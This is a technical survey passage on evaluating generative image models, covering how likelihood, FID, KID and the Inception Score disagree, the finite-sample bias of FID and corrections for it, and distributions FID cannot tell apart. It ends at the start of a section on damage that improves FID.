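Theis and colleagues also showed that even an exact likelihood says little about how samples look. Their argument, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre, starts from a model $p$ with an excellent likelihood and a model $q$ that produces only noise. A third model uses $p$ for 1% of its images and $q$ for the other 99%. Its log-likelihood on any image is

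$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\ge\; \log p(x) - \log 100.$$

The loss in log-likelihood is at most $\log 100 \approx 4.61$ nats per image, or 6.64 bits. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so this is about 0.002 bits per dimension. A model at 2.99 bits per dimension would rise to 2.992 at worst, even though 99 of every 100 images it generated would be noise. Differences between real models on CIFAR-10 can be thousands of nats, so a loss of 4.61 nats would be hard to notice in a table of results.

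Conversely, a model can produce realistic samples and still have a very low likelihood. For example, if a model picks a stored training image at random and adds noise too faint to see, every sample looks real. But a new photograph is far from all the stored images, so its probability under the model is extremely low. FID does not detect this fault. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) scored sets of 10,000 to 50,000 real ImageNet training images as if a model had generated them, and the sets got FIDs that would normally count as very strong.

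Replacing the noise in the 99% share with the lookup table combines the two constructions. The log-likelihood falls by at most 4.61 nats, and almost all the samples look real. Any model with a good likelihood can therefore be made to produce convincing samples without learning anything new.

Theis and colleagues defend likelihood's weak reaction to 99% noise by arguing that the noisy mixture would still work well for tasks such as filling in missing pixels or classifying images. Suppose a real photograph is 1,000 nats more probable under $p$ than under the noise model. The noise model's prior odds of 99 to 1 offset only 4.6 of those nats, so given the photograph, practically all the posterior weight goes to $p$. The mixture fails only at generating images from scratch, so whether its likelihood or its FID is misleading depends on what the model is for.

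These are constructed models, and the argument proves only that a model can have high likelihood and poor samples, or the reverse, not that this usually happens. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with higher likelihoods produced small image patches that fooled human observers more often. But all of those models were trained to maximise likelihood, and Theis and colleagues expected that the link might disappear with other training methods.

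### Estimating the likelihood of a GAN

Wu and colleagues tested models trained in three ways, using a better estimate of likelihood than the Parzen window. Instead of relying on random draws of the hidden inputs $z$, which almost always miss the values that could have produced an image $x$, annealed importance sampling approaches those values gradually, through a series of targets

$$f_t(z) = p(z)\, p(x \mid z)^{\beta_t},$$

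where $\beta_t$ rises from 0 to 1. At $\beta = 0$ the image has no influence and $z$ is a random draw. At each step, the algorithm raises $\beta$ slightly, multiplies a running weight by $f_t(z)/f_{t-1}(z)$, and then adjusts $z$ at random in a way that suits the new target. The final weight equals the likelihood on average. Wu and colleagues used 16 runs with 10,000 targets each. With no intermediate targets, the method reduces to the Parzen estimate.

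The logarithm of the result is again too low on average, so Wu and colleagues checked the size of the error. For an image that the model generated, they knew the $z$ that produced it. Running the procedure backwards from that $z$ gives an estimate that is too high on average, and the true value should lie between the two estimates. The gap between them was about 10 nats for one GAN and below 1.6 nats for the five other networks. The check works only on generated images, so the error on real ones could be larger.

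They trained variational autoencoders (VAEs), GANs and moment matching networks, which minimise a kernel distance like the one KID uses. They trained one version of each with 10 hidden inputs and another with 50. The table gives log-likelihoods in nats on MNIST test images, and higher is better.

| Model | Annealed importance sampling | Parzen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 inputs | 991 | 351 |
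| GAN, 50 inputs | 627 | 300 |
| Moment matching, 50 inputs | 593 | 277 |
| VAE, 10 inputs | 705 | 409 |
| GAN, 10 inputs | 329 | 260 |
| Moment matching, 10 inputs | 347 | 263 |

The larger VAE's log-likelihood was 364 nats higher than the larger GAN's, but its Parzen estimate was 51 nats higher. Wu and colleagues describe the two Parzen estimates as roughly level. The smaller VAE had a higher Parzen estimate than the larger one, although its log-likelihood was almost 300 nats lower.

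Wu and colleagues also could not tell the two GANs' digits apart by eye, although their log-likelihoods differed by about 300 nats. Memorisation did not explain the GANs' low scores, since the larger GAN scored only 21 nats better on training images than on test images, compared with 307 for the larger VAE. An uneven mix of digits did not explain them either. In 100 samples, the larger GAN drew 37 ones and a single two, but producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood of images of that digit by at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. The GANs fell short on individual images, failing to reproduce some of the real digits, including some from the training set, even with the best hidden inputs that the algorithm could find.

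The main objection is that Wu and colleagues gave the GANs a usable density by adding Gaussian noise of the same width to every pixel, and only the VAEs had trained with that noise. They responded by choosing the best width separately for each image, which gives an upper limit for any noise that treats all directions alike. The larger GAN gained 79 nats on held-out images, far less than the 364 it needed to match the larger VAE. But a VAE that learned a separate noise level for each pixel reached at least 2,200 nats on the same data, partly because pixels at the edge of a digit image are nearly always black. It beat the larger VAE in the table by more than 1,200 nats, over three times that VAE's lead over the GAN. The ranking therefore holds for noise that treats all directions alike, and the size of the lead has little meaning for other kinds of noise.

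### Modern GANs with a low FID

GANs have improved greatly since 2016, and *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (Friedman and Weiss, 2024) repeated the measurement on some of the best. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, had an FID of 1.88, compared with 2.92 for DDPM++, a leading diffusion model. Its estimated likelihood was much worse, at 7.27 bits per dimension compared with 2.99 (lower is better for both measures). An older GAN, a version of BigGAN, had a much worse FID than StyleGAN-XL, 8.7, but a better likelihood, 6.68. On ImageNet, however, StyleGAN-XL did better than BigGAN on both measures, with an FID of 1.94 compared with 8.54 and a likelihood of 7.29 compared with 7.59.

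Here too, the assumed noise largely determines the numbers. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, the noise had a standard deviation of about 34 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The peak of a Gaussian that wide corresponds to about 6.4 bits per dimension, so the GAN could not have scored better than that even if it had reproduced every test image exactly. At that noise level, it could not have matched the 2.99 it was compared with.

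Friedman and Weiss based the noise level on how closely each GAN could reproduce the training images. For each image, they searched for the hidden input that brought the GAN's output closest to it, and they used the average remaining squared error as the noise variance. Narrower noise would have made the training images less probable. The errors were large because the GANs could not reproduce particular photographs. When the search targeted a training picture of a bird, StyleGAN-XL produced a realistic picture of a different bird. The low likelihood therefore reflects a real failure, but FID does not measure it and a person looking at the samples would not notice it.

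A StyleGAN-XL trained only on birds assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of birds. Friedman and Weiss note that earlier research had found the same behaviour in models with exact likelihoods. In both kinds of model, a high likelihood for a single image is therefore weak evidence that the image resembles the training data.

### One architecture trained in two ways

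Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, avoided the noise problem by using a normalizing flow, whose likelihood is exact whatever the training goal, as the generator of a GAN. They trained the same architecture once to maximise likelihood, once adversarially, as a GAN, and once with both goals combined. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Inception Score (higher is better) | Exact bits per dimension (lower is better) | Parzen bits per dimension |
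|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 | 7.82 |
| Adversarial | 5.76 | 8.53 | 8.28 |
| Both | 3.90 | 4.21 | 7.79 |

The Inception Score and the exact likelihood rank the three models in opposite orders. The adversarial model's 8.53 bits per dimension is worse than the 8 bits that a model would get by treating all pixel values as equally likely. During adversarial training, the likelihood mostly got worse as the samples got better. The likelihood curves for training and validation images nearly overlapped, which is again evidence against memorisation.

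Parzen estimates ranked the combined model first on CIFAR-10, although the model trained on likelihood alone had a clearly better exact likelihood. On MNIST they ranked the likelihood-trained model above the combined one, although the combined model had the best exact log-likelihood, at 3,343 nats compared with 3,335 for likelihood training and 1,604 for adversarial training. The combined model's samples also scored best on a variant of the Inception Score for digits. A model trained for both good samples and good likelihood can therefore achieve both, at least on simple images.

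This comparison is cleaner than one between a GAN and a VAE because only the training objective differs, but it still doesn't show which measure better reflects the adversarial model's quality. The model's likelihood is too low for compression, while its Inception Score, nearly twice that of the likelihood-trained model, suggests that it is the better image generator. Grover and colleagues weakened both conclusions by testing a mixture with a Gaussian centered on every training image, much as in the lookup table. For some Gaussian widths, this mixture beat the adversarial model on both likelihood and sample scores, on both datasets. The mixture only produces training images with noise added, so neither a high sample score nor a likelihood above the adversarial model's shows that a model has learned to make new images.

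The experiment's results also may not carry over to ordinary GANs, because an invertible generator needs as many random inputs as there are pixel values, and most GANs use far fewer. The experiment scored samples with the Inception Score and its variant rather than FID, so it doesn't show how FID compares with likelihood.

### Images from a known distribution

In all these experiments, nobody knew the true distribution of the images. Researchers can rank models by KL divergence from data to model without knowing it, but *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) points out that this is not true of other divergences in the same family. The reverse KL divergence, from model to data, requires the true probability of each generated image. It heavily penalises a model for producing images that the data do not contain, which is closer to what people mean by bad samples.

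Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, obtained both divergences by generating their own data. They drew 100,000 images from ImageGPT, an autoregressive model trained on 32-by-32 ImageNet photographs, and treated these as the real data. ImageGPT gives the exact probability of any image, so the true distribution was known. They then trained new models on 70,000 of the images and kept the other 30,000 for testing. Four of the new models were autoregressive networks of different sizes, and two were variational autoencoders, for which they used a close lower bound on the likelihood. They saved a copy of each model every five epochs (passes through the training images) to get many models of varying quality to rank.

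Betzalel and colleagues measured agreement by Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The figures cover models trained for 15 to 45 epochs, after the rapid early progress:

| Measure | Agreement with KL | Agreement with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
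| FID | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| FID extrapolated to unlimited samples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| FID with standardised image resizing | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| KID | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Inception Score | 0.59 | 0.52 |

A value of 0.70 means that FID and KL divergence agreed on about 85% of pairs, and 0.59 means that the Inception Score agreed on about 79%. KID did better than plain FID in both columns. Extrapolating FID to unlimited samples raised its agreement without changing the features or the Gaussian formula, which suggests that part of FID's disagreement came from using too few samples. The same kind of extrapolation lowered the Inception Score's agreement with KL to 0.47.

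The disagreements were mostly between models of similar quality. After 15 to 20 epochs, both KL divergences changed slowly, while FID and especially the Inception Score still fluctuated sharply from one checkpoint to the next. Betzalel and colleagues concluded that FID follows broad trends but is unreliable for fine comparisons, and recommended dropping the Inception Score.

This is the most favourable evidence for FID among the comparisons with likelihood, but it comes from a narrow set of models. Betzalel and colleagues acknowledge that the test bed works only for models that have likelihoods, which excludes GANs. All six networks were also trained to maximise likelihood or a bound on it, as in the experiment by Gerhard and colleagues. The two KL divergences agreed with each other at 0.89, although they penalise opposite mistakes. That suggests the models differed mainly in overall quality,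 and that few gave up variety for realism or the reverse. The test bed contains no models like the adversarially trained flow, for which likelihood and sample scores diverge.

### Diffusion models and ensembles

Diffusion models allow a wider test because they produce good samples and have a computable likelihood. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FIDs, and that likelihood worsened considerably in a method that optimised FID. *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that published likelihoods come from different formulas, so they are not directly comparable between papers.

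One reason for the trade-off is that an error at a given noise level can affect a diffusion model's likelihood and its samples to different degrees. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) calculated the lowest error any network could reach at each noise level and measured how far several training methods fell short. Around one critical level, the methods that fell further short had better FIDs. Their lower accuracy there allowed a better fit at other noise levels, which mattered more for the samples.

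Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, tried to improve the network's predictions at every noise level at once. They trained five diffusion models on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and averaged their outputs at each sampling step. Averaging is almost certain to lower the training loss, because the squared error of an average prediction cannot exceed the average squared error of the individual predictions. The loss fell from 0.0284 to 0.0280, and the likelihood improved slightly.

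The ensemble had an FID of 4.98, worse than any of its members, which averaged 4.79 and reached 4.65 at best. KID barely changed, from 0.0008 to 0.0007. On the FFHQ faces, an ensemble of four models had an FID of 23.4, slightly better than the average member's 24.2 but worse than the best member's 21.7. Razafindralambo and colleagues got a better FID on the faces, 20.4, by picking one of the four models at random for each image. Pooling images from different models can lower FID because FID compares only means and covariances, in which the models' errors can partly cancel.

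These differences are small, and FID was computed from 10,000 images instead of the usual 50,000 and measured only once for each full ensemble. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that averaging harms the samples, but better evidence that a small gain in the training objective need not improve FID. Razafindralambo and colleagues also found a mismatch within a single training run, where the loss on validation images fell quickly and then levelled off while FID kept improving. When they added small random errors to a trained network's outputs, FID changed erratically.

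An ensemble of five also needs five times as many network evaluations as a single model. Even a slightly better likelihood means smaller files in compression, which might justify some of that extra computation. Judging by FID and KID, there is little reason to use it for generating pictures.

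## What mathematical analysis shows about bias and blind spots

FID computed from a limited number of images is too high on average, sometimes by enough to change which of two models looks better. This excess is a finite-sample bias, the gap between a score's expected value at a given number of samples and its value with unlimited samples. Using more images reduces the bias. Two very different distributions of features can also have an FID of exactly zero, and using more images doesn't fix this.

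### Why a perfect generator scores above zero

*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the bias for Gaussian features. In the simplest case, the researcher knows the reference distribution exactly. It has $d$ independent Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The generator is perfect, so its features follow the same distribution and the true FID is 0.

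The researcher draws $n$ images and computes their mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$. The reference has mean 0 and covariance $I$, the identity matrix, so the FID formula becomes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FID}} = \|\hat\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big((\hat\Sigma^{1/2} - I)^2\big).$$

Both parts are sums of squares. A sampling error in either direction therefore raises the estimate, and errors of opposite sign cannot cancel.

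The first part is the sum of the squared entries of $\hat\mu$. Each of the $d$ entries has mean 0 and variance $1/n$, so its square averages $1/n$ and the sum averages $d/n$.

For the second part, write $\hat\Sigma = I + H$, where $H$ holds the errors in the estimated covariance. For a small number $h$, $\sqrt{1+h}$ is about $1 + h/2$, so $(\sqrt{1+h} - 1)^2$ is about $h^2/4$. The same approximation works for matrices, and the trace is about a quarter of the sum of the squared entries of $H$. Each of the $d$ diagonal entries is an error in a variance, and its square averages about $2/n$. Each of the $d(d-1)$ other entries is an error in a covariance, and its square averages about $1/n$. The total is $d(d+1)/n$, which gives

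$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{FID}}\big] \approx \frac{d}{n} + \frac{d(d+1)}{4n}.$$

With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, estimating the mean adds 0.04 to the score and estimating the covariance matrix adds 20.98, so a perfect generator would score about 21. With 10,000 images, it would score about 105. Nearly all of the bias comes from the covariance matrix because it has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate, and each adds a small error.

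Real Inception features have a smaller bias because they vary far less in most directions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, one of $d$ perpendicular directions in which the features are uncorrelated. For a perfect generator, the analysis by Chen and colleagues implies a covariance term of about

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i + \sum_{i<j} \frac{\lambda_i \lambda_j}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}\Big].$$

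The fraction is never larger than the smaller of the two variances, so a pair of directions adds little to the bias if either variance is small. If 200 directions had variance 1 and the other 1,848 had almost none, the bias at 50,000 images would be about 0.2 instead of 21.

Chen and colleagues also measured the bias on seven image generators trained on ImageNet. Compared with a corrected estimate from 300,000 images, the ordinary FID was off by an average of 0.63 with 50,000 images and 3.59 with 10,000. These errors are far below 21 and 105, but they are still large for the best models, since an excess of 0.63 is nearly a third of a reported FID of 2.

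### No estimate of FID can be free of bias

Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no estimator of FID is unbiased for every distribution. They considered a generator that draws each image from one distribution with probability $1-\alpha$ and from another with probability $\alpha$. If an estimate uses $n$ independent images, its average over all possible samples is a sum of terms, each containing $n$ factors that are either $\alpha$ or $1-\alpha$. This average is a polynomial in $\alpha$, so the estimate can be unbiased only if the true FID is also a polynomial in $\alpha$, and it isn't always one.

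One feature is enough to show that it isn't. Let the reference have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the generator mix two Gaussians with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4. The mixture has variance $1 + 3\alpha$, and the true FID is

$$\big(\sqrt{1+3\alpha} - 1\big)^2 = 2 + 3\alpha - 2\sqrt{1+3\alpha}.$$

The square root is not a polynomial, so no estimate can be right on average for every $\alpha$. KID avoids this problem because it averages a similarity over pairs of images, which makes its true value a polynomial of degree 2 in $\alpha$. Such a polynomial can be estimated from samples without bias.

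The proof relies on mixtures, and so leaves open whether an unbiased estimate exists for features that are exactly Gaussian. Inception features are not.

### Equal sample sizes do not cancel the bias

Bias in FID can distort rankings even when researchers score all models on the same number of images, because the bias differs between models. It increases with the variance of the generator's features, so a generator with too little variety can have an advantage. Bińkowski and colleagues give an example with one Gaussian feature and 100 samples. A perfect generator, whose true FID is 0, gets an average estimate of 0.01504. A generator whose standard deviation is 1% too small gets a lower average estimate, 0.01489, even though its true FID is higher, at 0.0001.

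The difference is tiny with one feature, so they also built an example with 2,048. They used Gaussians with all negative values set to zero, which resemble Inception features more closely than ordinary Gaussians do. Generator B was truly better than generator A, but its features varied more:

| Images | FID of A | FID of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,133.7 | 1,136.2 |
| 100,000 | 1,128.0 | 1,126.4 |
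| Unlimited | 1,123.0 | 1,114.8 |

At 50,000 images, B's bias was twice A's (21.4 compared with 10.7), and the ranking was wrong. Repeating the measurement would not have exposed the mistake, because in 100 evaluations of each generator, A's worst score was better than B's best. At 100,000 images, the ranking was right in all 100 trials. The example shows that the ranking can be consistently wrong at the usual sample size, but not that this is common. The two generators' true scores differ by less than 1%, and both are far worse than those of any good image generator.

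Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, gave a general reason for the problem. FID is a smooth function of averages over $N$ generated images, and a Taylor expansion of such a function gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N] = \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N} + \text{terms of order } \frac{1}{N^2}.$$

The constant $K$ depends on how much the generator's features vary, so it differs between models. Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against $1/N$ for several GANs and found nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Those GANs had been trained on different kinds of image, which weakens the comparison. But Chong and Forsyth also separately trained two GANs with the same architecture, and which one had the better FID depended on $N$. They concluded that no comparison at a fixed number of images is reliable.

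They found that the Inception Score is biased in the opposite direction and is too low on average. Part of the score measures how many categories the images cover, and a small sample covers fewer than the generator can produce. A generator that made unmistakable pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet categories would have a true score of 1,000, but a sample of 100 of its images could not score more than 100. The size of this bias also depends on the model.

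Practical results are more reassuring. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (Khan, 2026) scored one CIFAR-10 diffusion network with two samplers, each at four step counts. Across these eight settings, FID averaged 0.66 higher with 25,000 images than with 50,000, the difference had a standard deviation of 0.16, and both sample sizes ranked the settings in the same order.

The offset fits the $K/N$ formula, under which doubling the number of images halves the bias. The drop in FID should therefore equal the remaining bias. A drop of 0.66 suggests that the scores from 50,000 images were still about 0.66 too high, close to the 0.63 that Chen and colleagues found on ImageNet.

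But this was an easy test for the ranking, because most of the settings had very different scores. The FIDs from 50,000 images ran from 15.28 to 59.13, and the closest two were 0.52 apart, or 0.36 apart with 25,000 images. The offset ranged from 0.35 to 0.82, partly because of random variation, so two models only 0.2 or 0.3 apart could have switched order. All eight settings also used the same network, which may have made their biases more alike than those of unrelated models.

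The ImageNet tests by Chen and colleagues covered seven models of more varied types, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. The error at 50,000 images still barely differed between them, averaging 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Chong and Forsyth are right that equal sample sizes don't cancel the bias exactly, but in these tests equal sample sizes cancelled nearly all of it. The remaining bias would matter only for scores within about a tenth of a point of each other.

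Scores from different numbers of images are much less comparable. Khan obtained an FID of 21.88 from 50,000 images and 24.37 from 10,000, using the same network, sampler and number of steps.

### Extrapolating to unlimited samples

The $K/N$ formula also suggests a correction. Suppose a model has an FID of 8 with 10,000 images and 6.5 with 20,000. Ignoring the smaller terms,

$$8 = \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{10{,}000}, \qquad 6.5 = \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{20{,}000}.$$

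The second bias is half the first, so doubling the second equation and subtracting the first removes $K$:

$$\mathrm{FID}_\infty = 2 \times 6.5 - 8 = 5.$$

The researcher doesn't need to know $K$ in advance. Here it turns out to be 30,000, so even 50,000 images would give an FID of 5.6.

The same calculation corrects the ranking in the example by Bińkowski and colleagues. Using the scores at 50,000 and 100,000 images, the estimate is $2 \times 1{,}128.0 - 1{,}133.7 = 1{,}122.3$ for generator A and 1,116.6 for generator B. Both estimates are within 2 points of the true values, and B now correctly ranks ahead of A.

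Chong and Forsyth generated 50,000 images, computed FID on 15 subsets of different sizes $N$, and fitted a straight line to the scores against $1/N$. The line's value at $1/N = 0$ estimates the FID for unlimited images. To check the method, they predicted the FID of 100,000 images from 50,000, and the predictions were close to the measured values. They also replaced the generator's random inputs with a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers the range of possible inputs more evenly. For one GAN, this reduced the standard deviation of FID from 0.058 to 0.044.

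Steadier scores help because extrapolation amplifies the random error that makes scores vary between random seeds. In the two-point version, if each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the extrapolated score has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Extrapolation can still be worthwhile. In the experiment by Betzalel and colleagues, extrapolated FID agreed with KL divergence more often than ordinary FID did.

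### How many images the best method needs

Extrapolation removes only the $1/N$ part of the bias. Chen and colleagues worked out how much error remains, and how well any method could do. They assumed that the features are exactly Gaussian, that the reference is known, and that variances and the distance between the means have a fixed upper limit. Leaving out constant factors, they found:

| Method | Error with $n$ images | Images needed for a fixed error |
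|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | $\sqrt{d/n} + d^2/n$ | $d^2$ |
| Extrapolated FID | $\sqrt{d/n} + d^3/n^2$ | $d^{3/2}$ |
| Best possible | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d$ |

The term $\sqrt{d/n}$ is random error, and the other terms are bias. The last column shows how the required number of images grows, not the number itself. For a network with twice as many features, ordinary FID could need four times as many images in the worst case, extrapolated FID about 2.8 times as many, and the best method twice as many.

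Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD) is the method that reaches this limit. Its idea is easiest to see in a simpler problem, estimating the square of an average $\mu$. Squaring the sample average gives too high a result on average, because the squared sampling error is never negative. Multiplying the averages of two separate batches gives the right answer on average, because the two errors are independent and their product averages zero. KID leaves out each image's comparison with itself for a similar reason.

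RTD applies this idea to the matrix square root in the FID formula. It uses a first set of images to estimate a rough covariance matrix, expands the square root as a series around that matrix, and estimates each term by multiplying results from separate batches. Chen and colleagues cut the series off where the remaining terms are negligible. They also proved that RTD needs at most a constant factor more images than the best possible method.

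The simpler methods failed badly in one of their simulations, which used 100,000 samples with 5,000 features and had a true FID of 5. Ordinary FID averaged 37.9, more than seven times the true value, with a standard deviation of only 0.014 over 50 trials. Straight-line extrapolation gave −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance. Some of its subsets had only about as many samples as features, so the terms beyond $1/N$ were too large to ignore. Extrapolation that also removes the $1/N^2$ term gave 6.9, and RTD gave 4.9.

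On real ImageNet generators, straight-line extrapolation worked much better. Nobody knows the true FID of these models, so the errors below are relative to RTD's own estimate from 300,000 images. They are averages over the seven generators, with 2,048 Inception features:

| Images | Ordinary FID | Straight-line extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.6 |
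| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

RTD was the most accurate method with 50,000 images but useless with 10,000. Its series converges only if the rough covariance matrix is accurate enough, and 10,000 images are probably too few for 2,048 features. Second-order extrapolation, which Chen and colleagues tuned to give less weight to noisier scores, was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the straight-line method with 50,000. The corrections took at most about 2 seconds, so they offset very little of the time saved by generating fewer images.

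Measuring errors against RTD's own estimate could favour RTD, so Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison at 50,000 images with two other reference values, the ordinary and the extrapolated FID from 300,000 images. RTD still had the smallest error on Inception features.

The theorems do not cover Inception features, which are not Gaussian, so the ImageNet tests are the main evidence that the corrections work in practice. Those tests used only seven generators trained on one dataset, but all the extrapolation methods did much better than ordinary FID at 20,000 images or more.

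### Different distributions with an FID of zero

Even a perfect estimate of FID would compare only means and covariances. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) states that if a score depends only on the means and covariances of two distributions, and is zero when these match, then for every distribution $P$ whose features vary at all, there is a different distribution $Q$ for which the score between $P$ and $Q$ is zero.

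The proof has two cases:

1. If $P$ is not Gaussian, let $Q$ be the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The two distributions differ, but the score is zero.
2. If $P$ is Gaussian, choose one principal direction in which it varies. Replace the bell curve along that direction with a two-peaked distribution that has the same mean and variance, and leave the other directions unchanged. The result is not Gaussian, but its mean and covariance are the same, so the score is again zero.

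The feature that measures the amount of grass in a picture gives an example of the second case. Over the real images it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so most pictures have a middling amount. Suppose half of a generator's pictures have a value of exactly −2 and the other half exactly 2. The mean is 0 and the variance is $\tfrac12 \times 4 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = 4$, the same as for the real images. The FID is therefore zero, although the generator never makes a picture with a middling amount of grass. The mean and variance would also match if the two halves followed less sharply peaked bell curves, centred on −1.8 and 1.8, each with variance 0.76.

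FID can also miss wrong combinations of features. Suppose three features record whether a picture shows grass, a dog and a ball, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. In the real images, each is present half the time, independently of the others. The generator gets grass and dogs right, but adds a ball exactly when both are present or both are absent, so it never makes a picture of a dog on grass without a ball. Any two of the three features are still independent, so every mean and covariance is correct and the FID is zero.

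Chen tested the same weakness on real Inception features. Two separate sets of 2,500 real ImageNet images had an FID of 19.5. Both sets came from the same distribution, so the score was entirely due to the limited number of images. Chen then constructed a two-peaked set of features with the same mean and covariance as the first sample, which gave an FID of 0.003. These artificial features scored far better than real ones because they reproduced the sampling errors in the first sample's mean and covariance.

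A larger sample does not help FID separate two distributions that have the same mean and covariance. In a test on CIFAR-10 features, Chen compared real images with a two-peaked distribution that matched their mean and covariance. With 2,000 samples, the FID was 24.5 for the two-peaked distribution and 24.3 for other real images. With 25,000 samples, the bias had shrunk almost exactly in proportion to $1/n$, but the two scores were still nearly equal, at 2.00 and 1.99.

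The proof shows only that wrong distributions with an FID of zero exist. To produce one, a generator would have to match about 2.1 million covariance values while getting other properties wrong, and ordinary training does not particularly favour this outcome. The risk is greater when someone optimises FID directly, as Chen did to give images of visual noise a better score than real photographs.

### What KID escapes and what it misses

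KID has an unbiased estimator, so models with different variances don't need different corrections. Its cubic kernel also compares the averages of products of up to three features, while FID uses products of at most two. In the example with grass, dogs and balls, the product of all three features averages 0 over the real images and 1 over the generated ones, so KID is above zero.

With a single feature, KID detects a lopsided distribution. Suppose 80% of a generator's pictures have a grass value of −1 and 20% have a value of 4. The mean is 0 and the variance is 4, so the FID is again zero. But the average of the cubed values is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 64 = 12$, compared with 0 for the real images. By the one-feature formula with $d = 1$, the true KID is $12^2 = 144$.

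KID has a blind spot too, though a smaller one. Chen notes that its true value is zero whenever two distributions agree on the averages of all products of up to three features. The symmetrical generator, with half its pictures at −2 and half at 2, meets this condition because its average cube is 0, the same as the bell curve's. Its average fourth power is 16, compared with 48 for the bell curve, but KID does not compare fourth powers. Likewise, a fourth feature could depend on the product of three others while every group of three stayed independent, and KID would be zero.

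KID also failed to detect Chen's artificial ImageNet features. The estimate was 0.000095 for the held-out real images and −0.00032 for the artificial two-peaked set, so the artificial features again scored lower.

Even a difference that KID can detect in principle may be hard to find in a small sample. Chen ran tests with 100 features and 100 samples in each set, reducing the spread of one set by 5% to 25%. The test based on KID detected the change less than a quarter of the time. FID needed 1,000 samples to detect a 5% reduction about three-quarters of the time. Normal evaluations use much larger samples, so both measures should do better there.

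Other kernels avoid the blind spot. With a Gaussian kernel, which gives a similarity of $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, the true distance is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical. Bińkowski and colleagues caution that this similarity falls off so fast with distance that it causes problems in high dimensions. To train their GANs, they preferred a kernel that has the same guarantee but falls off more slowly, although they used the cubic kernel for KID.

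Chen combined Gaussian kernels at two widths with a measure based on which samples are most similar to one another. Chen then shuffled the labels "real" and "generated" many times, recalculating the score each time, to judge whether a result could be due to chance. With 2,000 samples, this test detected the two-peaked CIFAR-10 distribution in all 20 repetitions. The features therefore contained enough information to tell the distributions apart, but FID discarded that information by reducing the features to a mean and a covariance.

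## What happens when real images are altered on purpose

Proofs can show that FID would miss certain faults, but not how its score changes with noise, distorted objects or missing classes. Researchers study this by altering a set of real photographs by a known amount and scoring it against unaltered ones. The score should worsen as the damage increases. This method needs no generator, and it needs no human judges because the researcher already knows which set is worse. Its main limitation is that it tests only the kinds of damage researchers think to apply, which may not resemble the faults of current generators.

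### Noise, blur, rectangles and swirls

When Heusel and colleagues introduced FID, they tested it on 50,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity faces. They damaged the photographs in six ways at three levels of severity and compared the results with the whole collection.

| Damage | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise mixed into the image | 25% | 75% |
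| Gaussian blur (standard deviation) | 1 | 4 |
| Five black rectangles, relative to image size | 25% | 75% |
| Swirl around the centre (strength) | 1 | 4 |
| Pixels turned black or white | 10% | 30% |
| Faces replaced by ImageNet photographs | 25% | 75% |

FID rose at every step for all six kinds of damage. The Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even moved in the wrong direction.

Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small change. They damaged the 160,000 training faces and compared them with 20,000 separate test faces, and did the same with CIFAR-10. The Inception Score worsened steadily for more kinds of damage than Heusel and colleagues had reported, which suggests that its erratic behaviour depended partly on the set-up. KID behaved much like FID. Together, the two experiments support FID and KID, but they are weaker evidence against the Inception Score than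 the first experiment alone seemed to be.

Even the mildest level in these tests is easy to see, so the results give little evidence about whether FID can rank two good generators. Much smaller alterations can change the score more than they should. In *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) took images from PFGM++, one of the best generators for CIFAR-10, and applied a faint blur, a slight reduction in the number of colour levels, or high-quality JPEG compression. They measured the Fréchet distance with features from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. The unaltered images scored 80, compared with 109 for StyleGAN-XL and 179 for the older StyleGAN2-ADA. After these changes, which a viewer can hardly see, the PFGM++ images scored worse than those of StyleGAN-XL, and in some cases worse than those of StyleGAN2-ADA. The effect was even larger with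 Inception features.

### Damage that improves FID

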